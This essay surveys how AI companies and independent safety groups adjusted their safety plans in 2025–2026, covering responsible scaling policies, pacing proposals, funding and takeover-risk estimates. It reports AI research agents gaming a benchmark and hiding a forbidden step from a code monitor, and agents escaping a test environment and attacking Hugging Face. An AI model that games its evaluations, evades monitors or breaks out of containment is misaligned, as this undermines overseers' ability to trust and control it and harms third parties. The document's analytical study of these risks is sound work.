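In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Broadly, Anthropic would now hold back on its own only if it had a significant lead.

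The company's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. By the rule above, this was a change of ends. The old policy promised that no Anthropic model would pass certain lines without certain safeguards, and the new one doesn't. The flood council would have made the same kind of change if it had replaced a promise to keep new houses empty until the wall was up with a regular report on the state of the wall. Anthropic could answer that its real aim is still to get the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI, and that the pledge was only a way of pursuing it. But outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic kept the pledge, and they could almost never show that it had failed at an aim that broad.

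Anthropic also accepts some risk in the rewrite. It lists what the whole industry should do separately from what it will do alone, acknowledging that its own actions may fall short of those recommendations.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. This is a fair correction to anyone who thought the company couldn't change its commitments, but it also means that the original pledge offered less protection than many readers supposed, and probably less than its tone implied. Anthropic has since revised the new version four times, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, compared with three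 revisions in the 29 months before the rewrite.

The strongest criticism of the new policy is that it lets Anthropic carry on in a close race, when a pledge to stop matters most and a company has the most to lose by stopping. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Each company can now point to the others as justification, and no company can remove the risk from competition by rebalancing its own plan.

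### Google DeepMind's narrower aims

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper sorts the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks, which arise when many people and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and mostly sets structural risks aside as a problem that one developer can't solve. By the classification rule, structural risks are therefore an accepted risk, at least for this plan.

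The company's ways had to suit an uncertain deadline. The researchers thought very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that the company could put in place at short notice with existing training techniques. They proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, as a hedge in case the training has failed.

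Both lines depend on AI capabilities growing fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and effort, an assumption the researchers, to their credit, stated openly. RAND's planners would call it a load-bearing assumption. Smooth growth would let Google DeepMind test its defences on each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives, but if capabilities jump, methods that worked on weaker models may fail together.

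The company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, lowered its own aim more plainly. The field's ambitious goal was to understand nearly everything a model computes. Much of the hope rested on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can read. In March 2025 the team reported that these had done worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it reduced its work on them. That December the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a "pragmatic" approach. It would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, use the simplest method that works, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

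The team changed its ends from understanding a whole model to answering particular questions about it. It did so because full understanding had come more slowly than it had hoped, while the models had become interesting enough to study directly. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in the same month. He argued that a tool that detects today's bad behaviour may fail on a later model, whereas a real understanding of how models work is more likely to carry over.

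Gao's objection is good, but the Google DeepMind team had run the experiment and got disappointing results, and such evidence should change a plan. The team's smaller aim would become a problem if people forgot the larger one and took a few useful detectors as proof that someone understands the models.

### Research by the systems themselves

Work on OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher continued after its team disbanded. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and in August 2026 researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper tests a limited version of the idea by examining whether AI agents can find training methods that make other AI models behave better.

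For each of ten known failures in AI models, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small, publicly available model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to requests that disguise a harmful purpose. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. A monitor then checked its code, and a separate program scored the result. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

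The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

If a model behaves well 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent after, the method has closed half the distance to 100 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5). Chen and colleagues combined these shares across the three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed half the distance on two tests and none on a third would score zero, where an ordinary average would give it 0.33, so the agents couldn't win by improving one test and neglecting the rest.

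The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the training chips. At the human rate, one idea that takes eight hours costs $1,200.

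The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would still be about 5 points above the average by luck.

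Some agents noticed this too. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated the test format in its training data or hidden a forbidden step from the monitor. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and the researchers excluded all 39.

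In a further experiment, an agent running on a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on a simulated behavioural audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for 60 hours' work. But the agent chose among more than 50 solutions by their results on the same kind of audit, whereas in the main experiments the audit was a separate check. The 65 per cent may therefore overstate how well the method would do on dangers the audit doesn't cover.

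### Extra means or a circular plan

AI agents that do safety research count as means under the classification rule, because they add research labour. Critics object that a company that depends on AI to make AI safe is relying on the thing it is trying to secure. Either description can be right, depending on whether anyone can check the agents' work without trusting the agents.

In Chen's main experiments, the researchers could mostly check the agents' work, because the tests existed before the agents started and the operating system kept the hidden ones out of their reach. Agents indifferent to safety could still have produced a method that worked. The researchers chose such tasks deliberately, and cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated research becomes dangerous where only fallible human judgement can catch the errors. Working out whether a highly capable model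 is concealing what it knows is a task of that kind. Companies most need automated help with these problems, because human researchers find them hardest, but that help is also hardest to trust there.

Even this study was somewhat circular, because Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that checked their code, and the reviewer that confirmed cases of cheating. Suppose three reviewers each miss one serious flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten. Mortgage analysts made a similar error before the 2008 crisis by treating linked defaults as independent. A company could reduce the problem by using a rival's model as the monitor, or by having people recheck a random sample of the results.

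AI labour also speeds up the work that creates the danger. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next model and 12 months to do the safety work for it. If AI doubles the speed of model building but makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, the model takes six months and the safety work takes eight, so the safety work finishes two months late. If AI speeds up both equally, they still finish together.

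Chen and colleagues expect something like the worse case. A test that takes 30 minutes gives an agent hundreds of chances to improve, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so research on them will be slower. Capabilities work usually gives quicker feedback. AI labour therefore adds to the means, but it closes the gap only if it helps safety research at least as much as it helps the rest of the company. If it doesn't, the company has to find the extra two months somewhere else.

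### Asking for time

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare for slowing down. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the use of AI in AI research through international coordination. The letter is closer to a hedge than to a pause, since it asks for a capacity that governments could use later.

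According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, there is evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, as the letter claims, but it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be. The post still supports preparing now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to clumsy measures such as broad bans on data centres. Officials would first decide what level of automation counts as dangerous, then give companies an incentive to respond when they reach it.

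A few days before the letter, OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for it when they escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Greg Brockman, its president, said that it had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

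In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But he argued that an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

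Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Outside evaluation is a change of ways, since it lets outsiders check what the companies already promise. In the other two steps, Amodei was asking for time and political support, which are means. He did not propose a halt to training, although some independent groups want an international one.

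By December the two companies had slowed down in several ways, at least by their own accounts:

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | Gave up much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| August | OpenAI | Some advanced training | Moved resources to safety |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Did safety and security work |
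| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security issues |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Exempted safety and security research |

Anthropic's delay shows how a company can turn time into other means. Dozens of engineers moved from work on making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said they would make up for part of the delay.

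### How much time the companies gained

Amodei recommended that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. This rule drew the sharpest criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that this had been too generous and that 85 km/h was closer.

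A rough calculation supports his point. Häggström supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter either way, because people and older models could keep improving the next model during the wait. Amodei called the 14 days a first small step and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. Even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. But Amodei's own estimate of the time needed suggests that he has so far offered less than a quarter of it.

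Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the companies paused at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed in October, had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, though it held back the general release of some newer models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. The piece accepts that Anthropic probably moved the start date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

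The embedded evaluators could answer some of this, since METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also complains that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or said whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

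Who should control the pace is a separate dispute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why an industry should regulate itself, especially when Amodei, who proposed it, was winning the race and preparing to list his company on the stock market. Amodei has moved some way towards this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

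So far, governments have not given Amodei the time he asked for. President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership called the proposal a Cold War tactic, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company can delay its own next model to gain time to secure it, and Anthropic seems to have done this for its security repairs. Such a delay doesn't give the whole field more time, because rivals keep working. Amodei's larger aim therefore depends on means that other people control.

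### A limit on how capable AI becomes

OpenAI has proposed making the safety problem smaller by limiting how capable models become. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later the company took a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and said these could rise as confidence in safety grows. They wanted developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI added that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

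In 2023 OpenAI set out to steer AI systems "much smarter than us" within four years. In 2026, with about seven months left, it proposed to restrict how much smarter they get. This resembles Huntington's second option for closing the Lippmann gap, reducing the threat so that the same forces would be enough. A temporary limit counts as means because it gains time, but a lasting one would change the ends. The new aim is more modest and, I think, easier to defend when aims are weighed against means.

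 Developers would still need a shared way to measure capability before they could agree a limit.

Pachocki suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be. Each company tests on different data, and developers can make a model much more capable after its initial training without changing its perplexity, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures. Without an agreed measure, a company could keep to the limit on paper while exceeding it in practice.

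### Grades for the plans

The newest independent rating of the companies' safety work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and still the edition listed on the institute's home page in early December. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

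The panel gave its lowest grades for "existential safety", which covers work to prevent people from losing control of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. All nine companies did better on sharing information. They averaged 1.6 for it and 0.4 for existential safety, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

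Averages of letter grades are open to the same doubts as the Australian checklist's totals, and the panel can judge only the work it can see. Still, the difference fits the companies' decisions. A company can acknowledge a gap by publishing a risk report, which takes few resources, but closing the gap takes researchers, computing power and time that it could use for its next product. The panel graded the companies before the August and September pauses, the arrival of embedded evaluators and Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security, so the next edition will be the first to cover those changes.

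## How independent AI safety groups close the gap

Charities, university teams, government agencies and small firms also work on AI safety, and they face a harder version of the companies' problem. Unlike Anthropic, which can delay its own next model, these groups can contribute only research, money, advice and argument, and they depend on companies or governments to act.

### About a thousand people

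In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These are one researcher's estimates. For 2025 he listed about 115 organisations and worked out their staff numbers mainly from their websites.

The 1,100 includes safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The total is about 1,000 without them, and about 860 without government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

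These figures could be too high or too low. The list includes one research group twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It gives a Cambridge research centre 25 people, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But the list also leaves out many academics who study AI safety outside safety organisations, and this undercount is probably larger than the overcount. An online tracker that uses a language model to sort papers found 954 on safety in 2026, only 150 of which had a dedicated safety organisation or funder behind them.

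*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a fuller count, made that spring for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS planned to publish the results later in the year. The contractor who gathered the data found some people holding senior posts at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations. He also struggled with groups that work on AI only part of the time, such as a fellowship programme that spends an estimated 10 to 25 per cent of its effort on AI.

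Nobody has a clean count of the people developing AI either. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that most measures lump together jobs that need very different skills. One rough comparison is the number of people who write papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026) reports 25,677 authors in 2025, up from 9,617 in 2022, using data from Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

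| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time AI safety staff | about 400 | about 1,100 |
| NeurIPS authors | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors per safety worker | 24 | 23 |

The safety field nearly tripled in three years, but the number of conference authors grew almost as fast. The stability of the ratio matters more than its size, because those authors include students, part-time researchers and some safety researchers, while many engineers who build the largest models never publish.

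### Nearly two billion dollars

Funding is growing much faster than staff. Manifund, a platform that lets donors fund projects directly, lists in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) what each large funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

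| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn |

The 2026 total is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a strict count of money from outside the companies would exclude it, reducing the total to $1.6bn. The foundation had also not published a list of its AI grants by November. Longview's $200m is a target from hiring material it has since taken down. The total also counts some money twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders.

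A grant announced in one year may also pay for several years of work, so spending will lag behind commitments. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $68m over three years for Epoch AI, a forecasting group, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and it committed another $352m in August 2026 alone.

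For comparison, 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years raised a total of $23bn, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), which cites The Economist. That averages $11.5bn a year, about six times the safety total for 2026 and twenty times the total for 2025. The figure leaves out the giant companies, so it understates the cost of AI development. It also includes Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised $8bn. That company's stated goal is to build superintelligence safely, so its funding could count as either safety or development spending.

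The safety totals also give little information about China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety work there has "basically no money", partly because Chinese charity law puts philanthropy under the leadership of the Communist Party.

### Money that cannot find people

If the number of people outside the companies grew by 21 per cent in 2026, the recent growth rate for technical staff, it would reach about 1,200, and funding per person would have risen from about $570,000 to $1.5m in a year. Some of that money will buy computing power and some is for later years, but the shortage has clearly begun to shift from money to people.

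MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise newcomers. Fellowships expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the entire field in 2025, and these people will need managers. METR, which evaluates AI models, could not hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, its chief executive told a reporter quoted in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Coefficient Giving also says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

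The money has come well before the means it is supposed to buy, as it did with the warships Congress ordered in 1940. Coefficient funds organisations early because they need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. The approach is probably right if the senior people they need exist. If they don't, larger budgets may mostly move the same people between groups.

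The money also depends on the companies whose work the groups are trying to make safe. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a further wave of giving, estimated at $40bn a year, was waiting on two stock-market listings. Coefficient also expects new money but calls the amount and timing unclear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how badly funding would suffer if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, are heavily exposed to AI. If half of the donors' wealth moved with those companies, such a crash would cut their total wealth by 40 per cent.

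One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is a fair point if disappointing technology causes the crash, but it is weaker if governments cause it by halting AI development, because inspectors and researchers would then have plenty of work and fewer donors to pay them.

### Asking governments to stop

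The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of its existence on the mathematics of making a very capable AI safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would now put policy and public communication before research. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood it far better.

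MIRI then put most of its effort into persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later its governance researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict some kinds of research.

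ControlAI, a London campaign group, had set out a similar aim in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024). In the first of the plan's three phases, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI that can break out of its environment or improve other AI at machine speed. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep those laws working despite rivalry between states. Once those institutions were in place, scientists would develop transformative AI under human control.

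Both groups' plans require several governments to agree, and they have very little of that agreement. By the end of 2025 ControlAI had won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is a good result for a small campaign, but the companies that matter most are in the United States and China.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubted that a moratorium could work without a way to verify and enforce it, and proposed relying on states' existing desire to keep rivals from dominating them.

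Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy*, borrows from nuclear deterrence. If one state made a bid for overwhelming AI power, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from making the bid. The paper also recommends that governments keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and build up their own economic and military strength in AI.

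The method's main attraction is that it needs no treaty and very little trust. But it works only if a state can see a rival's dangerous project in time and the rival believes the state will act. A research breakthrough may happen inside an ordinary data centre, where it is harder to detect than missiles in silos. If Washington would not risk a war over a Chinese training run, its threat is a bluff, as Britain's guarantee to Poland nearly was.

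### Asking for less

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith began the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* in February 2025, while he worked at what is now Coefficient Giving. He later joined Anthropic. He defines a solution as building superintelligent AI agents without losing control to them, and becoming able to get the main benefits they offer. He deliberately doesn't require a guarantee that holds for all time, or an AI with values so good that people could safely give it unlimited power, though other writers have wanted both.

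Carlsmith's smaller target makes a different method plausible. While AI systems are useful enough to help but not yet able to take over, he wants people to use AI labour to strengthen safety research, measure risk and make it easier to hold back dangerous development. This method has the circularity that Chen and colleagues' experiments only partly avoided, but researchers do not have to settle in advance what a perfect set of values would be.

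The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started from a much stricter standard. With a budget of £59m, it set out to build AI that provides a mathematical proof with each action it proposes. Engineers would describe a system such as a power grid in a formal model and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI could act only when it proved that the chance of those outcomes stayed below a limit.

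In late 2025 ARIA changed the programme's scope but kept the same standard of proof. It dropped a plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning part, because the companies' general models were becoming good at mathematics without it, and concentrated on the tools people need to write the specifications and check the proofs. Leaving the machine learning to the companies is sensible if they will develop it anyway.

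Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at IFP, the think tank that assessed the employees' open letter on pacing, published 23 recommendations on Noahpinion that were designed to do little harm if the feared risks never appear. Each had to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, cost little or bring clear benefits anyway, avoid handicapping careful companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. The recommendations include measures on transparency, diplomacy and technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Fist and Khan weren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so their plan, like the letter, is a hedge.

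### A plan for each level of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote his plans around the means other people might provide. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) he assigned a plan to each level of political will, and gave a rough guess of the chance that AI would take over in each case:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work | Chance of AI takeover |
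|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which treats a lead in AI as a top security priority | One to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 20% |
| D | Ten to thirty concerned employees at a company that does little | Almost none | 45% |

Greenblatt wants people to know what they would do under each plan, rather than aim only for Plan A and count anything less as failure. When will is scarce, a group has less time and computing power, so it chooses safeguards that need less of both and accepts more risk. This is close to what Lykke asked of planners, because the method changes with the means and the remaining risk is stated openly.

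The percentages are guesses that nobody can check, but they are a rough guide to where effort would help most. Moving a company from Plan D to Plan C would cut the risk by 25 percentage points, almost twice the 13 points cut by moving it from C to A. In 2026 events looked closest to Plan C, since Anthropic gave up part of its lead and governments declined to slow AI down.

### Sorting the plans

The rule used for the companies can also sort these seven plans and Coefficient Giving's, with one addition. A plan that needs staff, money or political support its authors don't have counts as seeking means from others.

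| Plan | Stated end | Means in hand | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Prevent extinction by superintelligence | Small staff, a widely read book, a draft treaty | Changes ways, seeks means from governments |
| ControlAI | No superintelligence for 20 years, then AI under human control | Small staff, some support in Parliament | Seeks means from governments |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No state gains dominance through AI or loses control of it | Its authors' contacts and reputation | Changes ways, seeks means from governments |
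| Carlsmith | Keep control and gain the main benefits | His own research | Lowers the end, changes ways |
| Safeguarded AI | AI with provable safety limits | £59m | Changes ways |
| Greenblatt | The lowest takeover risk that political will allows | Redwood's staff and a large grant | Changes ways, seeks means from companies and governments, accepts risk |
| IFP | A government ready to pace AI if it must | A think tank's staff | Seeks means from government, hedges |
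| Coefficient Giving | Progress on the most neglected problems of advanced AI | Over $1bn for 2026 | Adds its own means |

The table suggests that independent AI safety groups rarely lower their ends, and mostly change their ways or hope for means that others control. Only Carlsmith clearly lowers the end. Five of the eight plans change the ways, and five depend on governments or companies to provide something the groups can't. Only Coefficient relies mainly on adding means of its own.

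A reader who codes the plans differently could count up to four lowered ends, which would make the result an even split. ARIA dropped part of its programme, and IFP never took on the larger aim. MIRI once hoped to help make superintelligence safe and now wants to delay it, much as American officials in 1951 kept a unified Korea as an ultimate objective but settled for less in the meantime.

Eight plans are also too few to show much about the field. Even in a random sample, finding one plan in eight that lowered its end would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. This sample is far from random, because the plans are well known, and writers with bold aims are more likely to publish a strategy and attract readers. A group that has quietly settled for testing one kind of model failure has little reason to publish a manifesto, and groups that gave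 up altogether don't appear in the sample either.

### Why the ends stay large

Staff officers tend to change the ways partly because they have no authority to change the ends or the means. Independent AI safety groups also tend to change the ways, but they give other reasons. Lack of authority can't explain their choice, since a charity's board can quickly rewrite its mission.

MIRI argues that its end can't be achieved in part. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, preventing half of such systems from being built achieves nothing. The argument is valid, but its force depends on how confident one is in the premise. Someone who thinks a badly controlled AI would probably do limited damage first has good reason to want partial measures, because they might catch the AI at that stage.

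Smaller measures may also only move the danger elsewhere. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, a newsletter published after the American midterm elections of November 2026, argues that if some states block data centres, companies will build them in others, and that a national ban would push construction abroad. Engineers can also make models more capable by improving their algorithms, without new data centres. The newsletter concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on AI development itself.

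Soares gives a more tactical reason in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In his experience, officials respond better to people who state their real fears plainly than to people who ask for something mild and keep the rest to themselves. A campaigner who asks for a reporting rule when she wants a treaty also leads her listeners to think a reporting rule would be enough.

Political will differs from most other means because a campaigner's demands can change how much of it there is. The flood town has £12m whether it asks for a wall or a sandbag. If public support might grow within two years, a group that cuts its aim to fit today's support may be planning for less than it will have.

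Events in 2026 partly support this. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post from that autumn, reports that MIRI's book led Representative Greg Casar to take the risk of extinction seriously. Soares had planned to meet one member of Congress in Washington, and about six came to ask questions. The same post quotes a pollster who found that 64 per cent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while the industry's best-known committee raised nothing in its latest quarter.

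MIRI can't take credit for all of this, because the rush of interest came shortly after the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. The book may have mattered mainly by giving people a ready explanation once something alarming had happened, which would still be useful.

The support is also broad but not deep. The same pollster found that AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters. In the midterms, voters chose to restrict data centres or reject new ones on 44 of the 45 local and state ballot questions with complete counts. But according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, it is unclear whether a pause in AI development would get wider support among the newly elected officials. The treaty that MIRI wants would also need China to join.

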